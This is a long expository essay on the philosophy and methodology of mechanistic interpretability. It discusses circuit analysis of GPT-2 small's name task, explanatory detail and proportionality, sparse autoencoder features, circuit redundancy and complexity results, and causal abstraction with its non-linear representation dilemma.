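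Khemais notes that the usual checks of whether a direction is sufficient and necessary don't detect the illusion. The matching condition does detect it in this example, because B has a value of 1 that no ordinary sentence produces, and anyone who recorded B during the task would see this. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that under Makelov and colleagues' definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The disagreement is easier to understand in a trained model, where a direction may be nearly inactive on the sentences someone has tested but active on others. We know that B is idle in the toy example, but whether a direction in a trained model is unused depends on which inputs count as ordinary.

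### Where to draw the line

If a component is anything that lies causally between the start and end of a process, almost every head in GPT-2 small is a component. Each head adds to the running sum, and later heads and MLPs read the whole sum, so changing almost any head changes the scores at least slightly. In a worm's response to touch, the signal reaches the muscles through a limited set of neurons, so the definition rules out most of the animal. It rules out almost nothing in a densely connected network, so researchers have to decide how large an effect a part must have to count as a component.

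Wang and colleagues kept backup heads whose effect was above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Although they say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, a different threshold would give a different list of heads.

The choice of comparison sentence matters at least as much. With three-name sentences as the comparison, ablation ranks the induction head L5H5 second among all 144 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that L5H5 and the other three induction heads all drop out of the top 26 when the comparison sentence only swaps the two names. This is probably because the swapped sentence still has a repeated name in the same position. The heads that encode this position have similar activations in both sentences, so patching them changes little.

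A mechanism is always the mechanism for some phenomenon, so the method's dependence on a contrast is not a flaw. One of the two comparisons picks out the model's detection of a repeated name, and the other picks out its answering "Mary" rather than "John", given that some name is repeated. By stating the contrast, a researcher specifies which of these she is explaining.

A threshold can't be defended in this way, because the question "why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" gives no reason to treat an effect of 1.9% differently from one of 2.1%. Researchers should instead report how large each effect is and how the circuit changes as the threshold moves. If the same few groups of heads dominate at every reasonable threshold, the arbitrary choice does no harm. If the list keeps growing as the threshold falls, the experiments don't fully support the claim that *these* heads are the mechanism.

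### From making a difference to playing a role

We could know exactly which heads matter and still not know what any of them does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, using an example from songbirds. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss upsets downstream circuits, so the disruption alone is a poor guide to what the region contributes.

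The experiments on networks support conclusions of different strength, all of them relative to the prompts and the replacement values used:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation changes the output | The output depends on the part in these conditions | Whether the part carries the task's information or is a standing condition |
| Ablation changes nothing | Very little until likely substitutes are ablated too | Whether other parts compensate |
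| Patching in changes the output | The activation can change the answer, given the state of the rest | Whether the network does this in ordinary use |
| Patching in changes nothing | The part isn't enough by itself in this setting | Whether it matters together with others |
| The activation varies with the task | Information about the task is present | Whether any later part uses it |

When ablation, patching and recording all give positive results with matching activations, there is a good case that the part is a component. Even together, these results don't establish the part's role. To establish it, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the part supposedly performs and deriving predictions that a rival account wouldn't make, including predictions about what should stay the same.

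Some of the work on GPT-2 small meets this standard. The proposed role of the duplicate token and induction heads is to signal where the repeated name first appeared. If so, inserting their activations from a sentence with the repeat in a different place should give the S-inhibition heads the wrong position, and inserting them from a sentence with different names in the same places should have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues found that the first change caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads directly, and the second caused one less than 8% as large. Ablation alone would have shown that these heads matter, but not whether they signal the name's position or the name itself.

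A component's role can also differ from one task to another. Induction heads are known for copying, but in the Mary and John task their output serves as a pointer to a position, so their behavior on repeated text doesn't show what they do here.

The negative name movers are still a puzzle of this kind. Ablating them increases the model's lead for "Mary", and their weights show that they lower the score of whatever name they attend to, so both their relevance and their activity are fairly clear. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Ahmad and colleagues describe L10H7 as a counterweight whose opposition grows and shrinks with the signal from the name movers. The dose experiment supports this description but doesn't refute the hedging hypothesis, which is about why training produced such heads.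 Experiments on the finished model are unlikely to settle that.

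## How much internal detail should an explanation include?

A full copy of GPT-2 small includes every detail of the model but explains very little. Thompson repeats an old joke that if the goal were a faithful copy, the best model of a cat would be another cat, or preferably the same one. Researchers who explain how the model answers "Mary" therefore have to choose what to leave out. They could give the three-step summary, the seven groups of heads, all 26 heads, or the 768 numbers that each head adds at each position.

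### All and only the relevant parts

Craver proposed in *Explaining the Brain* that a complete constitutive explanation should cite all the parts, activities and organisation relevant to the phenomenon, and nothing irrelevant. Critics read this as a demand for as much detail as possible, and objected that scientists' best explanations leave most details out.

Craver and David Kaplan (2020) replied in *Are More Details Better?* that the critics had overlooked the word "relevant". They argued that, other things being equal, adding detail improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant. For them, a factor is relevant if it matters to why one thing happened rather than another, and a complete explanation needs only the relevant factors. An attention head that raises the scores of both names equally is therefore irrelevant to why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John", and leaving it out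 improves the explanation.

In *Compare and Contrast* (2021), Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accept the appeal to contrasts, but they think Craver and Kaplan are wrong to treat the phenomenon itself as a contrast. If each phenomenon has its own mechanism, one behaviour would then have as many mechanisms as there are alternatives to compare it with. It is simpler to say that the model has one mechanism for completing the sentence and that people ask different questions about it. Roughly, Kohár and Krickel propose comparing the mechanisms behind the two contrasted results and citing the differences.

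Depth is also a problem, because every part has parts of its own. An attention head consists of several matrices, a matrix consists of weights, and a computer chip stores the weights as electrical charges. Changing any of these could change the network's answer, so they all seem relevant, and an explanation might again have to include every detail.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel give a reason to leave out detail in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). One of their examples is a pattern of connections common in the gene networks of bacteria. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. A short burst of X ends before Y has built up, so Z stays off, while a long burst switches Z on. The pattern therefore filters out brief signals. The chemistry of the three genes would add nothing to this explanation, because anything connected in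 the same way, with a similar delay, would do the same. Leaving the chemistry out also shows the reader that the connections produce the filtering.

### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so both "because it was scarlet" and "because it was red" are true in a sense, but the second is the better explanation because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo called this proportionality, meaning that the cause includes enough to produce the effect and no more than the effect required.

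Woodward has since turned this idea into a test with interventions. We hold the coarse variable (red or not red) fixed and change the fine one (the exact shade) in every way that the coarse variable allows. If the effect never changes, the fine variable is irrelevant once we know the coarse one, and the explanation can omit it. The test also identifies descriptions that are too coarse. If someone says the pigeon pecked because the triangle was coloured, we can hold "coloured" fixed and change red to blue. The pecking stops, so the explanation needs more detail.

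The same test applies to a direction in a network's activations and the neurons that realise it. Take a layer of two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂, and suppose that the later parts of the network use only the combination

s = 0.6 n₁ + 0.8 n₂

The activations (3, 4) and (−1, 7) both give s = 5. Swapping one pair for the other changes both neurons a good deal and changes nothing later on. An explanation can therefore cite s and leave out the neurons, although s is nothing over and above them. Now suppose that some later part also uses

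d = 0.8 n₁ − 0.6 n₂

This is 0 for the first pair and −5 for the second, so the swap now makes a difference even with s fixed. The explanation also has to mention d, at least if the effect we care about depends on that later part.

In a trained model, the test can hold only approximately. Later heads and MLPs read the whole residual stream after GPT-2 small rescales each vector by its overall size, so a change in any direction slightly alters how much every other direction contributes. Researchers have to state how small a difference they will ignore and what range of activations they tested.

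How much detail an explanation needs depends on the question. For the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues gave the model's average lead for "Mary" over "John" as 2.31 P + 0.99 T, where P is the position signal and T is the name signal. With the original position signal, the lead is 3.30, 2.31 or 1.32 as the name signal goes from original to unrelated to reversed. With the position signal reversed, the lead is −1.32, −2.31 or −3.30. The name signal never changes which name is ahead. We can therefore explain why "Mary" beats "John" on average by the position signal alone, but explaining the size of the lead requires both signals.

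### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, set out another way of sorting descriptions in 1982. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain it with his example of bird flight. We can ask why birds can fly, which calls for aerodynamics and the way wings produce lift. Or we can ask how they fly, which calls for feathers, muscles and bones. For a system that processes information, Marr distinguished three levels:

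- **Computational:** what problem the system solves, and what an ideal solution would be.
- **Algorithmic:** which representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution.
- **Implementation:** how something physical carries out those steps.

For GPT-2 small, the computational level would cover predicting the next token and why the unrepeated name is a good prediction. The proposed algorithm is to find the names, drop the repeated one and give the other. It is less clear which level the attention heads belong to. They implement the three steps, which suggests the implementation level, but a programmer who runs the same weights on a different chip would call the heads part of the program.

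Behaviour that fits a formal system does not show whether that system describes the internal process or only the problem being solved. Griffiths and colleagues point out that somebody who reasons in accordance with logic may be applying rules of inference, or may be using a quite different process whose results come close to those of logic. They think modern networks do the latter. In their view, grammar and logic describe the problems that networks learn to solve, so they still help explain what networks do, even if nothing inside a network works like a rule of grammar.

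Marr's levels are three descriptions of one system, while the levels that Kohár and Krickel worried about relate a whole to its parts, as with an attention head and its matrices. The two kinds of level are easy to confuse because people who move from algorithm to implementation usually start describing smaller things too.

There is some evidence that the more abstract description is more stable. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while its components changed. The fact that GPT-2 small uses head 9 of layer 9 would do little to explain why language models in general can do this sort of task.

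### Explanations or sketches

An account that describes the steps without identifying the parts that carry them out is close to functional analysis, as Robert Cummins described it in 1975. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler ones and gives the order in which the system uses them. For example, a factory's capacity to make a car breaks down into the tasks on its assembly line. Cummins thought such an analysis was more interesting when the simpler capacities were much simpler than the original one and different in kind, and when their organisation explained more of the original capacity. The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts of the system. A child who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper multiplies single digits, carries and adds, and these are all capacities of the whole child.

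Philosophers disagree about whether a functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler ones, is already an explanation. In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver call functional analyses sketches of mechanisms. Some structure must have each simpler capacity, so the structures that exist limit which analyses can be true. Because a functional analysis leaves those structures out, they consider it an incomplete mechanistic explanation, which becomes complete when someone adds them.

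In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), Daniel Weiskopf replies that some psychological models explain without being sketches of a mechanism. A model of how people sort objects into categories may include stored examples and adjustable attention. Perhaps neither corresponds to a distinct brain region, since the brain may spread each over structures that also do other jobs. The model can still be explanatory because it can correctly predict what would happen if a person had seen different examples or attended to different features.

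Whether Weiskopf's examples are mechanisms depends largely on what counts as a part. If a part has to be in one place, he has a good case that they aren't. But Piccinini and Craver allow parts to be scattered, which makes his examples look like mechanisms whose parts are hard to find. In neural networks, researchers can often record and change scattered parts, even a direction that spans all 768 numbers of the residual stream. So for networks, the dispute seems mostly to be about the word "mechanism".

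An explanation need not include the internal detail that supports it. Suppose the three-step account of the name task were exactly right. A researcher might have needed dozens of patching experiments to find that out, but the explanation still wouldn't have to describe the heads she patched. In fact the account is only roughly right, which we can tell from the model's outputs on sentences that mention both names twice, without looking inside the model. How to check in general that a network carries out a proposed algorithm is a separate technical problem.

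### Choosing the parts

Hu and colleagues list several kinds of parts that an explanation can cite, including neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of activity across a whole population of neurons, and the path of that activity over time. They recommend treating the choice among these as a hypothesis. Researchers tend instead to assume that the phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method happened to give a result.

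The cited evidence is mixed, but individual neurons are sometimes the right parts to use in an explanation. In a monkey's prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read facts about the task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding those that individually responded to those facts. A search for single selective neurons would have missed this. In artificial networks, how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Yet other researchers have found single units that respond to recognisable things and change the network's behaviour when manipulated.

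Anyone who searches for a circuit also has to decide in advance what counts as the smallest part. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists this among the method's assumptions, along with the assumption that each smallest part performs only one operation. If a head does two jobs, a search over heads can keep or drop the head but can't separate the jobs. Induction heads suggest that some heads do have two jobs, since they copy repeated text and also signal a position in the name task.

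### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for parts finer than heads and more meaningful than neurons. An autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of the one under study. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions that it learns, and the f's say how strongly each direction is present. There are usually many more directions than x has dimensions. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total of the f's, so only a few of them are above zero on any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and give it a label, such as "cryptographic keys".

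The researcher chooses how many directions the autoencoder has, and the features depend on that number. A feature in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) whenever the text is about cats and (3, −1) whenever it is about dogs. Let the penalty be the squared error plus a tenth of the total activation, with each feature active at full strength.

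| Features available | Squared error | Total activation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 1 | 3 | 1.30 |
| "Cat" and "dog" | 0 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| "Animal", "cat rather than dog" and "dog rather than cat" | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |

An autoencoder with room for one feature does best with "animal", but with room for two it does better with "cat" and "dog", and "animal" disappears. The third set reproduces the activations just as well and keeps what the two animals have in common, but it incurs a slightly higher penalty because two features have to be active at once. The underlying network is the same in every row.

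Williams and colleagues say that people see splitting as a problem because they assume there is one true set of features still to find. The splitting in the example doesn't show that the features are artefacts. "Animal" is to "cat" as red is to scarlet, and either may be proportional to some later effect. Instability between autoencoders of the same kind is more worrying. Hu and colleagues mention a 2026 finding that independently trained autoencoders can learn different individual features even when those features occupy the same subspace (the set of directions taken together). If that holds widely, an explanation that cites the subspace is better supported than one that cites a feature within it.

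### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits vary in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions of yes-or-no inputs, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a single network often had several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched its internal states under intervention. The number of such explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

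Some of these explanations may be compatible. Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, with two hidden units. One unit is on if at least one input is 1, the other is on only if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. We could also describe the network by saying that the two units together count the 1s, and that the output is 1 if the count is one. This second description is coarser because it treats the two units as a single part, but it doesn't contradict the first. Two explanations are rivals only if they disagree about the result of some intervention, so we can't tell how many are rivals just by counting the valid explanations.

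Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that perform the same copying task in five language models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and word set, using fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between attention heads and MLPs and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

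In the largest model, the circuits for the rarer words kept about 3.2% of the connections, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared only a little over half of their connections, and two from different bands shared only slightly fewer. Because overlap was low even within a band, these differences are weak evidence that the model has extra machinery for rare words.

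Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections shared by all five conditions and adding those found for only one band. In the largest model, the added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own band. Only 1–2% of the single-band connections reappeared reliably when the search was repeated. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the specialisation was illusory and that the search had picked different samples from a set of interchangeable connections.

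To check that this negative result wasn't a failure of their method, the researchers trained small transformers that did use different parts for two different rules, and the method found the difference. They note that the method would miss specialised features inside a head, because it treats heads and MLPs as the smallest parts. It would also miss an advantage of about a percentage point.

Many different pruned circuits are each enough for copying in these models, which shows that the network has redundant parts. It doesn't show that there are many equally good explanations of what happens in the intact network. Similarly, either kidney can regulate the blood plasma by itself, but a healthy person has one mechanism that includes both kidneys. By Craver's norm, a circuit that leaves out working alternatives is incomplete, however faithfully it reproduces the output.

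The study also found that many researchers claim more detail than they test. They list particular connections in a circuit, but let every chosen head keep *all* its outgoing connections when they test it. This lenient test overstated accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Such results support claims about which heads matter, but not yet about which connections matter.

### The cost of leaving out everything irrelevant

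Satisfying the "only" in Craver's norm takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads might be the circuit for a task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a clever method could avoid searching through every possible circuit. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts.

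One problem is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem has been proved NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on *every* input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't make it easy in general, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

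Removing parts one at a time is fast, but it can stop while there are still unnecessary parts left. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either changes the output by 5, so a method that tests single parts keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small oppose one another in a somewhat similar way, though they don't cancel exactly.

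Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron *known* to be indispensable to it. The others may or may not be. Such a circuit is easy to find. If a researcher removes the neurons one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and, we may assume, wrong once they are all gone, so at some step it changes from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit. By testing the halfway point and repeating this on whichever half contains a change, the researcher can find such a step among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC and similar methods succeed at roughly this easier task. That would explain why their circuits often contain dispensable parts and why the methods do much better on some tasks and settings than on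 others.

These results are about the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to analyse than that. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Their theorems don't contradict Craver's norm, which is about what a complete explanation would contain, whether or not anyone can find it. But they are a reason to doubt any claim to have found *the* minimal circuit in a large model, unless it comes with an argument that the search couldn't have missed a smaller one.

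### One true decomposition?

Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and they expect different aims to favour different decompositions. They argue against what they call the One True Decomposition, the idea that a network has a single correct set of parts. Many researchers write as if it had one, and Williams and colleagues quote phrases such as "the true, disentangled features" and the old metaphor of carving nature at its joints. Biologists may study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a molecule, and none of these levels is the real one. A neuron's firing, for example, is a single activity in an account of a brain circuit but a whole mechanism to someone who studies ion channels.

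Pluralism fits the cases above, where the position signal is the right variable for one question about Mary and John and too coarse for another. A pluralist can still hold that some decompositions are wrong. Dividing the copying circuits by word frequency, for example, implies that the connections found for rare words will help mainly with rare words, and they don't. Pluralism has less to offer when two decompositions serve the same aim but predict different results for the same intervention. At most one can be right about that intervention, and researchers have to run it to find out.

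### The charge of reductionism

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole mechanistic approach. They regard large networks as complex systems, like brains or the weather, and doubt that anyone can explain such a system's behaviour in terms of its small parts briefly enough for people to follow. They would rather work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something recognisable and that researchers can read and adjust.

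Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation isn't reductionist in this sense, because it doesn't treat lower levels as more important or more real than higher ones. The reply works against the general charge, and it means that the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend supports mechanistic explanation. They want to explain outputs by patterns of activity across thousands of neurons. Those patterns are part of the network's internal organisation, so the explanations are still subpersonal but use larger parts.

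The reply doesn't address their doubt about whether the work will succeed. Even if every level is equally valid, a large model might have no level at which a manageable number of parts accounts for most of what it does. As Thompson argued against Lillicrap and Kording, the true explanation may simply be complicated. So far the evidence is mostly about narrow tasks. A few groups of heads explain much of how GPT-2 small picks a name, and a shared core explains nearly all of the circuits' success at copying in most of the Pythia models. Neither result is much evidence about how a model writes an essay or what makes it refuse a request. For behaviour like that, a useful test would be whether the list of parts levels off or keeps growing as researchers add new kinds of prompt.

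## When does a network really carry out a given algorithm?

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", roughly by dropping the repeated name. A program that counted each name's occurrences and picked the rarest name would give the same answer. Matching a network's outputs is therefore not enough to show that the network carries out a particular algorithm.

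Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for an explanation. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. The state sᵢ that the explanation implies at layer i should be close to the model's activation xᵢ there, at every layer and for all the inputs in question.

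Applying this definition requires a translation between a list of 768 numbers in the network and a step such as "John is the repeated name." Matching on ordinary inputs is also too weak a test, since a network may hold information that no later part uses. Causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one, addresses both problems by including an explicit translation and requiring the two models to agree under interventions.

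### Intervening and translating

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this description, with activations as the variables, and so does a computer program.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether the pairs stand in the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not managed it. A simple algorithm for the task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three more variables:

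- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("different") otherwise.

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0. If we intervene and hold B₁ at 1, C becomes 1.

Now let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as this algorithm. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if

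τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes have to lead to the same place.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers usually want to know that, so they ask for a constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable its own group of neurons and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Any remaining neurons are ignored.

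### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show such a match. It uses the function ReLU(n), which is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

so h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the first two inputs, and h₃ + h₄ is the distance between the other two. The second hidden layer is

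k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99 k₃ − 0.99 k₄)

To translate, we read B₁ as 1 if h₁ = h₂, read B₂ as 1 if h₃ = h₄, and read C as 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. We can then patch h₁ and h₂ from one input into another:

| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Translation |
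|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, "different" |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, "same" |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) with h₁ and h₂ from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, "same" |

The last row agrees with the algorithm when B₁ is held at 1. One match is weak evidence, but we can check every case. The later steps use only h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each of these sums is 0 or 1. If both are 0, y is 0. If exactly one is 1, y is 0.01. If both are 1, the total before the last ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0. The algorithm gives the same verdict as the network in all four cases.

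A wrong translation fails the test. Suppose we assign B₁ to h₁ alone and read it as 1 when h₁ is 0. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is already 0, so patching in its value from (1, 1, 1, 1) changes nothing. The network still answers "different", but the algorithm with B₁ set to 1 answers "same".

An algorithm can be behaviourally faithful to this network without being explanatorily faithful. Suppose an alternative algorithm compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, and then compares the results. It gives the same output as the original on all 16 inputs, because both algorithms output "same" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the network can't be carrying out the alternative, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set the whole first hidden layer to 0, so neither that layer nor any later one can encode whether A₁ equals A₃.

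Trained networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention. If every patch came from the same input it went into, the figure would only measure how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

### Variables that don't line up with neurons

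Training has no reason to keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the problem with a network whose output should be 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees:

n₁ = 0.94 x₁ + 0.34 x₂

n₂ = −0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The next step undoes the tilt, adds x₁ and x₂, and checks whether the total is 2. The input pair (1, 0) gives neuron values of (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). Suppose we take x₂ from the second pair and put it into the first. The algorithm then has two 1s, so it outputs 1. If we try to make the same change in the network by copying n₂ across, the total is 1.77, and if we copy n₁ instead, it is 0.23. Neither total is 2, so the network outputs 0 in both cases, even though it does contain x₁ and x₂ and add them.

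The patch works once we change coordinates. We undo the tilt on both runs, replace the second coordinate, and put the tilt back. The neurons become (1.28, 0.60), the total is 2, and the network outputs 1.

With a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and co-authors, learns it. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates the algorithm's variable may occupy. The method starts with an arbitrary rotation and takes many pairs of inputs. For each pair, it runs the network on both inputs, rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and lets the network finish. It then compares the output with what the algorithm gives under the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used to train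 the rotation.

When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they couldn't match any sets of its neurons to B₁ and B₂ until they applied a learned rotation to the neurons' activations. Geiger and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned to use the algorithm psychologists had proposed, which some of them thought a neural network could not learn.

Because the search uses the algorithm's answers as its targets, a flexible enough translation might produce those answers by itself, even if the network does not carry out the algorithm.

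### Rocks and walls

Philosophers raised this worry long before anyone patched a network. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every simple automaton. Suppose a program passes through the states P, Q, P, Q, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄. If we define P as "r₁ or r₃" and Q as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

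David Chalmers replied that these mappings are too easy to construct, because they treat the object's whole state as a single unit and cover only what actually happened. He required the object to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with causal relations between them that would also hold in other circumstances. A rock has nothing that corresponds to what the computation would have done with a different input. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise, so one might expect it to avoid Putnam's argument.

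### Every algorithm for the task

It isn't safe unless something limits the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any one-to-one translation of each layer's activations, instead of only rotations. They proved that under five assumptions a network carries out *every* algorithm for its task, in the sense that all the patches give the right results. The assumptions are:

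- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can, even if the list never ends.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations or other would lead to each possible output.
- The network is big enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to make room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions seem reasonable for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The hand-built network above does not satisfy it, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm there.

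Roughly, the result is possible because each input leaves distinct activations, so a translation can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and write that value into its own coordinate. The remaining coordinates can record which input it was. After a swap, the coordinates hold a combination that no real input produces, such as the record of one input with the variable's value from another. The translation back can send this combination to any activations, so we choose ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires, and the match with the algorithm comes entirely from the translation.

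Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how such a translation can mislead. Its variable D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing later uses D₁. The circuit computes another variable, D₂, from all four inputs in one step and outputs it. We can still define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. On (1, 0, 1, 1), both D₁ and D₂ are 0, so B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, just as in the algorithm with two comparisons. To change B₁ to 1 and keep B₂ at 1, we have to set both D₁ and D₂ to 1. The output then changes as it would in the algorithm, but only because we have overwritten D₂, which is the output.

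Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily translations of this kind can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks as the translations and added layers to make them more flexible. On the task with two pairs, rotations had trouble finding the algorithm's variables in the third layer of a trained network, as in earlier work, but the flexible translations found them in every layer. In a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the most flexible translation still reached an accuracy above 80%.

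They then studied the name task in the Pythia language models. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but with a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect at every stage of training and even before it started.

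These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also pose a bigger problem for anyone who uses the method, because the theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that training would find one. Training sometimes fails, as it did for one of the algorithms for the two pairs. That algorithm copies the first input and computes everything else in one step, and its accuracy stayed near 50% under every translation that Sutter and colleagues tried. They attribute this to translations that were too small. A successful search might therefore still be some evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, but not if the same search succeeds on random weights. Anyone who reports a match with a flexible translation should run that comparison.

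### Restricting the translation

The simplest response is to allow only rotations, or only linear translations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope from a method that detects how the model does the task. Besides being convenient, the restriction makes sense because later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction, so a linear variable is at least available for them to use.

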